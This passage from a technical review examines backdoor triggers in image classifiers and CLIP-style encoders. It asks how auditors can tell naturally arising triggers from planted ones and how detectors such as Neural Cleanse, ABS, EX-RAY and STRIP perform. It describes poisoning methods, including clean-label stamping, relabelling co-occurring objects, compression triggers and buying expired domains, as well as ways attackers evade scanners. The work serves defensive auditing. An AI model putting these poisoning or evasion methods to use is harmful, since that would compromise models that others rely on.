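The word "equally" is too strong, however. An attacker who plants a trigger can choose a convenient one, such as a common sticker, and doesn't need the finished model. An attacker who searches for a natural trigger by optimisation needs the model or a close substitute, and the resulting pattern may consist of exact pixel values that compression or a camera would alter. The success rates in the study come from digitally altered pictures, so they are weak evidence of how well printed patches would work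 in front of a camera.

The argument also doesn't help anyone repair the model. If a logo causes the trigger, the marketplace can remove it from the training pictures, but cleaning the pictures won't help if the cause is the architecture. An auditor can therefore reject a model for having a trigger of unknown origin, but shouldn't blame the dataset or its supplier on that basis.

### Newer scanners and current encoders

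Most recent work on trigger inversion still concerns planted triggers. *InverTune* (2025) searches for a mask and a pattern in models such as CLIP. It works directly with CLIP's embeddings and typically needs only a few hundred steps. According to the paper, it can also reconstruct triggers spread over the whole picture. But it is designed to remove planted backdoors, so its results don't show how often such a search would succeed on a clean CLIP model.

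An encoder doesn't output a class label, so a search like this needs a different target. For CLIP, an auditor can look for a patch that moves the embeddings of many pictures towards that of a phrase such as "a photo of a kettle". The result could be hard to interpret, because CLIP responds to written words in images. The optimiser might produce something like the word "kettle", which would reveal nothing about marks in the training data. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 have no text embeddings to use as targets, so it makes more sense to search the finished classifier that a developer has built on top of the encoder.

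*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a method for auditors who can send pictures to a model and read its answers but can't see its weights or training data. The method divides a picture into regions, replaces one region at a time with plausible background, and checks whether the label changes. It examines pictures that somebody has submitted, so it can't discover a trigger before anyone has used it.

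Researchers usually test a scanner by planting a trigger and checking whether the scanner recovers it. In a comparison on language models, *CSO-LLM* (2026) found that several earlier methods recovered a planted word for some combinations of dataset, model and poisoning rate but not others. This test is harder to apply to natural triggers because there is no original to compare the result with. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* treats natural triggers as a separate problem, with sections on finding "natural vulnerabilities" in clean models and probing them with patches.

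No study seems to have repeated the search by Tao and colleagues on current transformer encoders. Their ViT was trained only on CIFAR-10, which is far smaller and less varied than the web data used to train CLIP or SigLIP. Natural triggers may well be weaker in newer models, since the carton watermark had much less effect on one CLIP model than on older networks, but an optimised patch is a much harder test than a watermark. Until someone runs that test, an auditor can't assume that a classifier built on a modern encoder is free of small natural triggers. The auditor should search for triggers class by class and measure the effect of each one on images that the search didn't use.

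## Telling a natural signal from a planted trigger in the training data

An auditor who finds that the marketplace's model responds to the agency's logo may want to know whether somebody planted the logo in the training data. The agency might print it on every picture it sells, or an attacker might have stamped it on 300 correctly labelled kettle pictures, which would be a clean-label attack. Both could produce exactly the same files. A program that reads only the files would then give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one.

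### Why the pictures alone can't settle the question

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* generalises this argument. Defences often treat poisoned pictures as outliers, an idea from robust statistics, which assumes that most of the data come from a distribution with a known shape and that an attacker chooses the rest. If heights in a population follow a bell curve, for example, fifty people recorded as 2.6 metres tall are obviously suspicious. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so nobody can calculate how many cat pictures in a dataset should include a hat.

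Researchers generated pictures of hats, pasted them onto varying numbers of ImageNet's cat pictures, and left the labels alone. After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". The altered pictures are fairly realistic, since people do photograph cats in hats, and their labels are correct. The dataset could look much the same if a photographer who liked such pictures had supplied them.

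Their other example is the ImageNet tennis ball mentioned earlier. It works without any change to the training data, and the researchers point out that most definitions would count it as a backdoor. It is a weaker example than the hat because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. A hat isn't part of what "cat" means, so that example shows more clearly that a planted trigger can look like an ordinary spurious feature.

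The argument rules out a detector that works on every possible trigger without assumptions, but evidence can still favour one explanation over another. If a small black square appears on pictures of ships, dogs and trucks, all labelled "frog", an attacker is a much better explanation than a photographer. That conclusion depends on assumptions about how photographers and labellers behave, and an attacker can try to violate them.

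### What existing defences assume

Many defences search a trained model's internal features for outliers or unusual clusters, on the assumption that poisoned and clean pictures are separable there. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned pictures that blend in. These defences can also flag clean data, because the kettle pictures with the agency's logo may form their own cluster.

Other defences make assumptions about the trigger itself, such as its size or shape. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for small triggers, so it can miss a hat, which can be large without looking out of place.

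Another approach is to assume that poisoned pictures don't help the model classify clean ones. This makes sense for a dirty-label attack, where a toaster labelled "kettle" teaches the model something false. The assumption also comes closest to separating planted triggers from natural ones, since the agency's pictures do help the model recognise kettles. However, correctly labelled kettle pictures that an attacker has stamped also help it recognise kettles.

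The last group of defences assumes that, in the clean data, the features a model needs appear in more pictures than the attacker can alter. One such defence trains many models on separate parts of the dataset and lets them vote. Suppose 180 of 250 models vote "toaster" and 70 vote "kettle". An attacker who altered ten training pictures can have affected at most ten models, so "toaster" would still win by at least 170 to 80. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to identify the poisoned pictures. But if the classifier is to stay accurate, the guarantee can cover only small attacks, because many useful features appear in only a few pictures. It also doesn't cover a logo that was already on 309 pictures.

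### Feature strength

Some assumption is unavoidable, so the researchers assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, a choice tied to how well an attack works. A feature is any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as "has the logo", and its support is the set of training pictures that have it.

To measure strength, one trains many models on random subsets of the dataset S. For a picture z from the feature's support, one keeps only the models whose subset S' left out z and contained exactly k pictures with the feature. The output function g is the average result of these models, averaged again over all the pictures in the support:

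g(k) = average of f(z; S') over z in Φ(S), with |Φ(S')| = k and z not in S'

Φ(S) is the support in the whole dataset, and |Φ(S')| is the number of pictures in the subset that have the feature. The result f is the margin, i.e. the model's score for the label that z has in the dataset minus its highest score for any other label. If an attacker has changed the label of z, the margin uses the changed label. The feature's strength is the gain from one more picture that has it:

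s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For example, suppose the average margin on pictures with the logo is −1 if the model has seen no other such pictures, 2 if it has seen 100 and 2.2 if it has seen 200. The strength then averages 0.03 over the first hundred pictures and 0.002 over the second hundred. Grass and sky are weak features in this sense, but a rare breed of dog is a strong one, because each extra picture of it helps the model a lot with the others.

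If p training pictures have the trigger and each subset contains a fraction α of the dataset, a typical subset has about αp pictures with the trigger. The assumption compares features at this point:

s(αp) for the trigger ≥ s(αp) for any other feature + δ

The assumption covers all other features with the same number of pictures, and δ is some positive gap. The researchers give two reasons for it. First, a successful attack has to raise g from a low value at k = 0 to a high value at k = p, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. Second, if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one. The second reason also makes the method attractive for finding natural triggers, but it means that a feature's strength is no evidence of whether someone planted it.

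### Finding the pictures that help each other most

An auditor can estimate the strength of a known feature just by training models on subsets. But in a search for a planted trigger, nobody knows which pictures have it. The researchers therefore use datamodels, which predict a model's margin on picture z from the list of pictures it was trained on:

f(z; S') ≈ sum of w(i, z) over all pictures i in S'

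The weight w(i, z) is roughly how much the margin on z rises when picture i is in the training set. The researchers fit these weights to the results of models they trained. For a dataset of n pictures, the weights form an n-by-n table W.

The strength of any feature is then approximately the average weight in the table that pictures with the feature have on each other, minus the average weight that pictures without it have on them. If one logo picture raises the margin on another by 0.010 on average, and a picture without the logo raises it by 0.001, the strength of the logo is about 0.009. The subtraction is necessary because the subsets have a fixed size, so adding a picture with the logo means removing one without it.

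To find the strongest feature, one can therefore look for the group of pictures that help each other most. For a group G of p pictures, the quantity to maximise is

Σ (z in G) [Σ (i in G) w(i, z) − (p / n) Σ (all i) w(i, z)]

The first sum inside the brackets is the effect of the whole group on picture z, and the second is the effect p average pictures would have. For example, if the group raises the margin on z by 6 and the same number of average pictures would raise it by 1, z adds 5 to the total. Choosing a group means choosing a set of rows of W and the matching columns, so this is a maximum-sum submatrix problem.

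If the strength assumption and the datamodels are both accurate enough, the best group consists of exactly the pictures with the trigger. But no known fast method always finds the best group, and the auditor doesn't know p, so the researchers use an approximation. Their program starts from a random group, repeatedly makes the swap of two pictures that raises the total most, and stops when no swap helps. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes between 10 and 5,120. Each picture's score is the sum of 1/k over the final groups that contain it, where k is the size of the group. The defence then deletes the highest-scoring tenth of the dataset and trains a new model on the rest.

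### Tests on CIFAR-10

The researchers tested the method on eight planted attacks against CIFAR-10. They trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. The table gives the results. A training picture is "marked" if it contains the trigger, and the AUCs measure how well the scores separate marked pictures from unmarked ones.

| Attack | Share of pictures marked | AUC, marked pictures known | AUC, search | Accuracy on triggered pictures before | Accuracy after |
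|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.943 | 19.90% | 85.06% |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 0.609 | 0.923 | 12.92% | 83.13% |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 0.980 | 0.744 | 49.57% | 84.11% |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 0.977 | 0.802 | 10.67% | 83.72% |
| 5. Clean-label, pictures also perturbed | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.934 | 75.58% | 83.72% |
| 6. Clean-label, pictures also perturbed | 5% | 0.999 | 0.932 | 41.89% | 84.79% |
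| 7. Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 0.970 | 0.911 | 71.68% | 84.02% |
| 8. Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 0.983 | 0.955 | 52.08% | 84.66% |

The first AUC column is a check of the assumptions, because its calculation uses the true list of marked pictures. In seven of the eight settings it is between 0.970 and 0.999, which suggests the trigger was an unusually strong feature there. An auditor wouldn't have that list, so the search column, which ranges from 0.744 to 0.955, is a better guide to how well the method finds marked pictures in practice.

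The AUC was only 0.609 in the second setting because a random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 of the 2,500 marked pictures. With that many, the networks had already learned the trigger so well that adding one more made no difference, so the strength was essentially zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.993, and the researchers used these smaller subsets for the search as well. The argument for the assumption therefore has a gap, because a successful attack guarantees a large strength at some k, but not at every k. An auditor who doesn't know how many pictures are marked would have to try several subset sizes.

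The method worked as a defence in all eight settings. In the first, it cut the attack success rate from 87.94% to 0.81%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because the method deletes so many pictures. In the first setting it deleted 5,000 although only 750 were marked, so at least 85% of the deleted pictures were clean. Deletion by this method is therefore poor evidence that any single picture was marked.

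An earlier defence, which assumes that poisoned pictures don't help with clean ones, gave slightly higher accuracy on triggered pictures in the first six settings. The new method was clearly better only in the last two, where the attacker stamped correctly labelled pictures and did nothing else. In setting 8, its accuracy on triggered pictures was 84.66%, compared with 71.27% for the earlier defence. The attacks in these last two settings are the most similar to the agency's logo, so the result is encouraging for finding natural marks, but less so for telling them apart from planted triggers.

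### What a detector returns when nobody has attacked

Every dataset has a strongest feature, so on a clean one the search would still return groups of pictures, and the defence would still delete a tenth of the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* reports no test on a clean dataset. The group might be the kettles with the agency's logo, but it might also be a rare dog breed or a set of near-identical photographs. Deleting the rare breed would make the model worse at recognising it. A run on unaltered CIFAR-10 would at least show whether planted triggers are much stronger than anything that occurs there naturally. Until someone does this, an auditor should treat the groups as candidates to inspect and put through an insertion test.

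Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, did run a detector on a dataset with no known attacker. They trained a CLIP model on the 2.3 million pictures they could still download from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures. Their method looks for pictures in unusually empty regions of the model's embeddings. In its basic form, the score of picture q is

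(1/k) Σ [distance from q to its kth nearest neighbour / distance from o to its kth nearest neighbour]

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of q. If the distance is 0.6 for q and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3, which means that q is much more isolated than they are. The version that the team used on CC3M also adjusts each ratio for how quickly the number of pictures grows with distance. In tests with planted triggers and a ResNet-50 encoder, it separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of at least 0.97 for every attack. With a vision transformer, the AUC for one clean-label attack was only 0.71.

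On the original CC3M, the highest-ranked pictures included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which websites had substituted for deleted photographs. The team also found 798 similar pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset, with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". In the team's own attacks, 0.01% was enough to plant a patch trigger with a 100% success rate.

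Huang and colleagues suspected that the cakes had become an unintentional trigger. They used a version of Neural Cleanse to search for one in their own model and in a public model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset. The patterns they recovered had success rates of 92.38% and 98.92% on ImageNet test images. They take this as confirmation of their suspicion, but such a search can also find working triggers for classes that nobody has poisoned. Running the same search for captions that occur only once or twice would show whether the result is specific to the cakes.

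The word "unintentional" also rests on inference. The most likely explanation seems to be that a stock picture site reused one caption for a whole series, but the team doesn't describe checking who posted the pictures or when. The detector gave high scores to planted patches, dead links and birthday cakes, so an auditor can't tell from a high score alone which of these a picture is.

### Genuine photographs with false labels

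Some planted triggers consist entirely of things that occur naturally. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* uses the graph of co-occurring objects described earlier to find everyday objects that appear with many others. For example, Open Images has many pictures of jeans with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas or horses. The researchers first drop links based on fewer than 15 pictures. They then look for the largest set of classes that appear with the trigger object but rarely with each other. If the classes often appeared together, a model might connect the target label with, say, guitars instead of jeans.

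Finding these pictures isn't enough to produce a backdoor. The researchers also have to relabel the ones with jeans as the target class, while leaving pictures of the same objects without jeans alone. They required at least 200 clean pictures and 50 with the trigger per class, and excluded triggers such as hands and eyes because these could set off the backdoor by accident. In the main experiments, a fifth of the training pictures had false labels:

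| Training data from Open Images | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Pictures with the trigger object assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 79% | 0% |
| Relabelled, classes often appear together | 58% | 63% |
| Relabelled, classes rarely appear together | 72% | 68% |

The 0% result shows that an object can be common in a dataset without being a trigger for a given class. Jeans appear beside many things, so in the original data they are weak evidence for any one of them. But the researchers chose the target classes, so jeans could still make a clean model more likely to predict another class, such as "skateboard".

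The attack is hard for an auditor to spot because the false labels are the only trace it leaves in the dataset. Every file is a real, unedited photograph, and a picture of a guitarist in jeans is ordinary. Standard defences did badly on models trained on the relabelled data. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in only 16% of them. Another method, spectral signatures, flagged 65% of the relabelled pictures, but removing the flagged pictures and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

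### Compression as a planted trigger

Ordinary image compression can also be a planted trigger. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Can Attack*, applied lossy compression to some of the training pictures and gave them the target label. With 5% of the pictures altered, the attack succeeded 99 to 100% of the time on handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and faces. The models were about as accurate on ordinary pictures as models attacked with two established methods. Models trained with one compression format as the trigger often responded to a different format too, with success rates between 41% and 100% depending on the dataset and the formats.

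Yang and colleagues also report a success rate of almost 100% after altering roughly 10% of the training pictures without changing any labels. This clean-label attack gives the target class a different compression history from the other classes. Several datasets for detecting AI-generated pictures have the same kind of difference by accident, because their developers combined JPEG photographs with generated PNG files.

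Counting file formats and compression settings would reveal the link whether it was natural or planted, but not the reason for it. Evidence of double compression doesn't help much either. The attacker in the study recompressed face pictures that were already JPEGs, but websites and messaging apps do the same to millions of pictures every day. To tell whether the compression was deliberate, the auditor needs evidence from outside the pixels.

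### Labels that contradict the pictures

A dirty-label attack leaves wrongly labeled pictures, which an auditor can look for even if the trigger is unknown or absent from the dataset. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. On CIFAR-10, changing 1,500 of the 50,000 labels made a network assign 99.7% of the pictures from one class to another when the trigger was added to them. No training picture contained the trigger, so a search for suspicious marks in the training data would find nothing.

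Their simplest check compares each picture's label with those of its nearest neighbours:

d(i) = number of the k nearest neighbours with a different label / k

If a picture is labelled "kettle" and 18 of its 20 nearest neighbours have other labels, d is 0.9. The result depends heavily on the features used to measure nearness. For an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, the check had an AUC of 0.546, barely better than guessing, with features from a network trained on the altered labels. That network had learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats. With features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without those labels, the AUC was 0.967.

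Deleting the suspicious pictures didn't always remove the backdoor. For an attack that turned trucks into deer, deleting 6% of the data with a related check stopped the attack. For three other pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained. A better AUC didn't always lead to a safer model, so the two researchers recommend judging a check by retraining on the pictures it keeps. All these results come from CIFAR-10 and one type of network.

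Wrong labels alone don't prove an attack, because every large dataset has some. The pattern of the errors is more informative. Suppose 2% of the marketplace's labels are wrong in general, and a certain sticker appears on 300 pictures. We would expect about six of those pictures to have wrong labels, probably spread over several classes. If 290 of the 300 show other products but are labeled "kettle", chance is not a plausible explanation, and the same process probably produced both the sticker and the labels. That process could be an attack, or it could be a faulty upload tool that adds the seller's sticker and fills in "kettle" whenever the category is blank.

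Correct labels are even weaker evidence. They make a dirty-label attack with that mark unlikely, but the 300 kettle images with the agency's logo would be correctly labeled whether or not an attacker had stamped them.

### File history and upload dates

Older copies of the pictures can show when a mark appeared. If the agency's own archive has the same 300 kettles without the logo, somebody added it later. The auditor can then ask whether the agency added it, for example when preparing previews for customers. If the archive copies already had the logo before the marketplace existed, an attack on the marketplace's model is very unlikely. If the agency also puts its logo on pictures of toasters and irons, it probably wasn't trying to link the logo with kettles.

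A file's metadata is weaker evidence than records the uploader can't change, such as the marketplace's server logs, because anyone can edit the creation date or software name stored in a file.

Many web datasets are lists of links, so the picture behind a link can change after the curator has checked it. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker could poison 0.01% of such a dataset by buying expired web domains for ten dollars. An auditor can check for changes by comparing each downloaded file's digital fingerprint with one recorded when the curator collected the link, if one exists. A mismatch proves that the file has changed, but the change may be harmless. The placeholders in CC3M, for example, would also produce mismatches. If the domain has also changed owners, and the new files share a mark and a label, deliberate replacement becomes much more likely. Matching fingerprints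 rule out a later swap, but an attacker could still have posted marked pictures before the curator found them.

Upload dates can show whether pictures arrived together. Suppose 300 marked kettles came in from dozens of accounts over four years, starting long before the marketplace decided to train a model. An attacker would have had to anticipate the model and spend years uploading pictures, so an ordinary habit of sellers is the better explanation. If all 300 arrived in one afternoon from accounts opened that week, somebody probably coordinated the upload, but a new supplier importing its catalogue would produce the same burst. To tell these apart, the auditor could contact the account holders or check whether the accounts also sell anything.

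These checks would be useful for the 798 birthday cake pictures in CC3M. The case that the trigger arose by accident would be strong if all the pictures came from one stock site's long-standing catalogue, and weak if they came from many recently bought domains.

### Whether the link appears in independent data

The auditor can also collect new pictures from suppliers who didn't contribute to the original dataset and count how often the mark appears in them. Suppose the new collection has 500 kettles and 4,500 other products, and the mark appears on 60 of the kettles and 10 of the others. The link between the mark and kettles then probably comes from how people photograph or sell kettles, because an attacker would have had to reach the new suppliers as well. The carton watermark, which appears in both ImageNet and LAION, is a real example.

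If the mark is missing from the new pictures, the auditor learns much less. It would be missing whether an attacker had altered only the original dataset or an agency had supplied pictures only to that dataset. The copyright tag on the PASCAL VOC horses, for example, wasn't an attack, but it might well be missing from another collection of horse pictures.

Two datasets of web pictures may not be independent, because both can include the same page and therefore the same marked picture. The auditor should remove duplicates and near-duplicates before comparing the datasets, and ideally use pictures taken before the suspected attack or obtained directly from photographers. If the link between the mark and the label persists, that shows only that the mark has a natural source. An attacker who noticed the link could still have added more marked pictures to the original dataset. The auditor might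 detect this if the link is much stronger there than in the new data.

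## Telling a natural trigger from a planted one in a trained model

An auditor who has only a downloaded classifier, a few pictures of each class and a trigger that a scanner has found cannot use upload dates or older copies of the training pictures to tell whether the trigger was planted. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS treat an unusually small trigger as a sign of tampering, so a small natural trigger can cause a false alarm.

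### Why scanners flag clean models

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a natural trigger in a clean ImageNet model. A 25 × 25 pixel patch in the top left corner made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. When enlarged, the patch looks something like a junco's eye and beak.

They found many more cases in the TrojAI competition, where teams had to identify which models in a mixed set had planted triggers. In round 2, the models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. One clean model had two classes of blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch that resembled the target class's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model. The signs differed so little that the patch was as small as many planted triggers.

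A stricter size limit would make a scanner miss the larger planted polygons, which ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels in this round. But when Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models. False alarms also became more common in Round 4, which gave the teams only 2 to 5 clean pictures instead of 10 to 20, because a patch that fools a model on five pictures is easier to find than one that fools it on twenty.

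False alarms are a serious problem if planted triggers are rare. With a limit of 900 pixels, ABS flagged 254 of the 276 round 2 models with planted polygons and 218 of the 552 clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had planted triggers, ABS would flag about 9 of those 10 and 391 of the 990 clean models at the same rates, so only about one alarm in 44 would be correct.

### How EX-RAY compares features

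EX-RAY checks whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of features that separate the victim class from the target class. Antlers, for example, help distinguish deer from horses, so a patch of antlers that makes the model classify horses as deer counts as natural. A purple polygon that makes the model classify one traffic sign as another does not, because it is unrelated to the difference between the signs.

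The method divides the network at one of its last convolutional layers. The first part, g, turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, each of which records where some pattern appears. The second part, h, turns the maps into a label. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of maps that it has to swap between two pictures to swap their labels. A mask M holds one value for each map and works as in the stamping formula, but it mixes in the other picture's map instead of a fixed pattern. For a victim picture v and a target picture t, the mask must satisfy

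h((1 − M) * g(v) + M * g(t)) = target class

h((1 − M) * g(t) + M * g(v)) = victim class

The search starts with every value at 1, which swaps all the maps and therefore the labels. It then lowers the values as far as it can, with a heavy penalty whenever either condition fails. If there are several pictures of each class, the program pairs them at random and looks for one mask that works for all pairs.

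Both conditions are necessary because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the victim class as well as by adding features of the target class. On the round 2 models with polygon triggers, the full method found 198 of the planted triggers, while a version with only the first condition found 157. Each raised 19 false alarms.

EX-RAY computes two masks. M₁ separates victim pictures from ordinary target pictures, and M₂ separates victim pictures from the same pictures with the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if

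sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β × min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

On the left, min takes the lower of the two values for each map, so the sum measures how much the masks overlap. β is usually 0.8. For example, suppose a layer has four maps, with masks M₁ = (1, 0.8, 0, 0) and M₂ = (1, 0.6, 0.2, 0), which each sum to 1.8. The overlap is 1.6, which is more than 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, so the trigger is natural. If M₂ were (0, 0.3, 1, 0.5), the overlap would be 0.3.

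The search is partly random, and two different sets of maps may have the same effect, so a trigger that fails this comparison gets a second test. EX-RAY uses M₁ to swap maps between victim pictures with and without the trigger, and M₂ to swap maps between victim and target pictures. If the labels swap as intended more than 80% of the time in both directions for both masks, the trigger still counts as natural. EX-RAY judges a model clean if all the triggers the scanner found count as natural.

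### The effect on false alarms

Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to the triggers that ABS found in three rounds of TrojAI models and in a small set of ImageNet models:

| Models and type of planted trigger | Models with planted triggers flagged: ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged: ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
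| Round 2, colour filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, colour filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, colour filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

On the TrojAI models, EX-RAY removed 78 to 91% of the false alarms but also 15 to 30% of the correct ones. In the example of 1,000 downloads, ABS with EX-RAY would flag about 7 of the 10 bad models and 34 clean ones. That is a large improvement, although five out of six alarms would still be false.

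The researchers chose the size limits for ABS on the same models, which may inflate these results. But the method also did well on the competition's hidden test models. Adding EX-RAY raised the AUC of ABS from 0.736 to 0.892 in round 2, from 0.822 to 0.900 in round 3 and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round 4. It also helped Neural Cleanse, whose false alarms in round 2 fell from 332 to 73, though its correct alarms also fell, from 180 to 127.

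Some of the remaining errors are easy to explain. In one model with a planted trigger, the victim and target signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border. The planted trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY treated it as part of the difference between the signs. In a clean model, two signs were so similar that almost any small disturbance could make the model classify one as the other. The patch that ABS found didn't resemble either sign, so EX-RAY classified it as planted.

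An attacker can cause the first kind of error on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a model so that pictures with the trigger had internal features like those of the target class. At the highest attack strength that still left the model usable, ABS with EX-RAY flagged it, but also 13 of 20 clean models, presumably because the researchers had to loosen the threshold to catch it. The attack at that strength also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures to 82%, compared with 89% at the lowest strength.

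### A watermark that nobody planted

In another test, an attacker had trained CIFAR-10 models to label pictures that combined a car and an aeroplane as "bird". ABS recovered a patch with wheels, and EX-RAY correctly classified the trigger as planted because birds don't have wheels. That reasoning would give the wrong answer for the agency logo in the marketplace's dataset, because kettles don't have agency logos but nobody planted the logo.

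Suppose one feature map in the marketplace's model responds to the logo, one to spouts and one to handles. If the auditor's sample kettles have no logo, M₁ contains the spout and handle maps and M₂ contains only the logo map, so the masks don't overlap. The second test fails too, because swapping the logo map between toasters and plain kettles changes nothing. EX-RAY would therefore report an attack.

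The result could be different if some of the sample kettles have the logo. When the spout and handle maps of such a kettle are replaced with a toaster's, the logo remains, so the model may still classify the image as a kettle. M₁ must then include the logo map as well. If all the values are 1, M₁ adds up to 3, M₂ adds up to 1, and their overlap is 1. That exceeds 0.8 × 1, so EX-RAY would classify the logo as natural.

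The answer thus depends on which pictures the auditor has. The logo appears on 30% of the marketplace's kettle pictures, so a random sample of five would miss it 17% of the time and a sample of two 49% of the time. ImageNet's validation set has no watermarked cartons, so samples from it would always miss the watermark. Samples from the training set would include the watermark, but also any logo that an attacker had stamped on correctly labelled pictures, and EX-RAY would classify that logo as natural too.

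Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a natural trigger between two dissimilar classes may come from a bias in the dataset, but none of their tests used a natural watermark. The TrojAI signs appeared on random backgrounds, so the clean models probably had little besides the signs to learn from. The large reduction in false alarms is therefore good evidence about triggers like antlers but weak evidence about triggers like logos.

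For a model trained on a public dataset, the auditor can also test the trigger on models of the same design that other people trained on the same data. If it works about as well on all of them, tampering with the downloaded model is an unlikely explanation, although someone could have altered the dataset. If it works only on the downloaded model, tampering is more likely but not proven, because natural triggers don't always transfer between models.

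### Detecting pictures that contain a trigger

The marketplace could also try to catch triggers as sellers submit their pictures, without asking where the triggers came from. STRIP, a detector built for planted triggers, blends each submitted picture with many clean ones and records the model's predictions. A toaster blended with a knife or an iron should leave the model unsure. A strong planted trigger should survive the blending and produce the same confident answer every time. STRIP measures the uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy:

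H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. If the model divides its probability equally among four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives "kettle" 97% and one other class 3%, the entropy is 0.19 bits. STRIP rejects pictures whose blends have unusually low entropy.

Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on natural triggers in 20 clean ImageNet models. They set the threshold so that STRIP rejected 1% of clean pictures, then measured how many of 1,000 pictures with a trigger got through. For patches meant to work on every class, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the pictures on only 3 of the 20 models according to the 2022 preprint, or 4 according to the published version. For patches aimed at one victim class, it missed fewer than 20% on one model. For feature-space triggers, which change colours or textures, it missed at least 20% on every model, although for some models the search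 had found no working trigger of this type that covered all classes.

Tao and colleagues explain that a planted trigger is foreign to the pictures, while a natural one uses features the model learned from ordinary data. When STRIP blends in a clean picture, the natural trigger mixes with similar features in that picture and no longer stands out. This is plausible, but planted triggers could also survive blending because they are stronger. Training on stamped pictures can make a model respond to a planted trigger far more strongly than the attack requires. The search for a natural trigger stops at a change just large enough to work on intact pictures, so blending may easily make it too weak to work. Testing natural and planted triggers that survive the same amount of fading would help to separate the two explanations.

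The same study tried activation clustering, which takes all the pictures that a model assigns to one class and splits them into two groups by their features in the last hidden layer. If the groups are clearly separate, one of them may consist of pictures with a trigger. To measure the separation, the method uses the silhouette score, which for a single picture is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to pictures in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other. With a = 2 and b = 8, the score is 0.75. The average scores for sets that included natural triggers overlapped with those for clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with triggers.

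PatchCleanser, which covers parts of a picture with black masks and checks whether the prediction stays the same, did no better. It could guarantee the correct label for only 0.20% of pictures with natural patches and for none of those with the other trigger types tested. Tao and colleagues point out that its masks are too small for triggers spread over a large area, which explains its failure on colour filters better than its failure on patches.

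A marketplace that relies on these detectors would therefore miss most natural triggers. An alarm from STRIP makes a strong planted trigger more likely, but the lack of an alarm is little evidence that a model has no planted trigger, since STRIP could also miss a weak one.

### Natural artefacts that set off planted triggers

The opposite confusion also occurs, when an ordinary picture happens to contain something like a planted trigger. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StealthMark*, studied this in medical segmentation, where a model marks which pixels of a scan belong to an organ or a growth. They planted triggers so that a model's owner could later prove a copy was stolen. When the trigger is present, the model slightly changes its confidence without changing the final outline, and a small detector reads the change from the model's output.

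One of the triggers was a black edge, which many colonoscopy pictures have naturally. On colonoscopy pictures with no added trigger, the detector reported the black-edge trigger 55.94% of the time for nnUNet, 52.51% for Swin-UNet and 43.45% for SAM. Text and colour patches caused fewer false activations, between 15% and 28% for the first two models. The paper's rates for SAM, 0.0012% and 0.0073%, can't be right as shares of the 798 test pictures, because a single picture is 0.13% of them.

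The black-edge figures probably overstate how often natural edges set off the trigger. They cover all the clean pictures, including those without a black edge. Some of the false activations may also be detector errors, since the detector's reported success rate for black edges on this dataset was only 58% for Swin-UNet, 61% for nnUNet and 77% for SAM. Comparing clean pictures with and without a natural black edge would show how many.

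Another experiment by Yu and colleagues provides some further evidence that natural edges interfere. They planted conventional black-edge triggers, which make the model draw a wrong outline. nnUNet's Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas on a scale up to 100, fell from 71 to 29 on colonoscopy pictures but only from 92 to 90 on heart ultrasound. They attribute the difference largely to natural patterns that resemble the triggers. However, the colonoscopy dataset is also smaller and harder, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

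If a hospital finds that black edges disrupt its model's predictions, it can't conclude that the model learned a natural shortcut. Somebody may have planted a black-edge trigger that ordinary scans set off by accident.

### Natural and planted triggers compared

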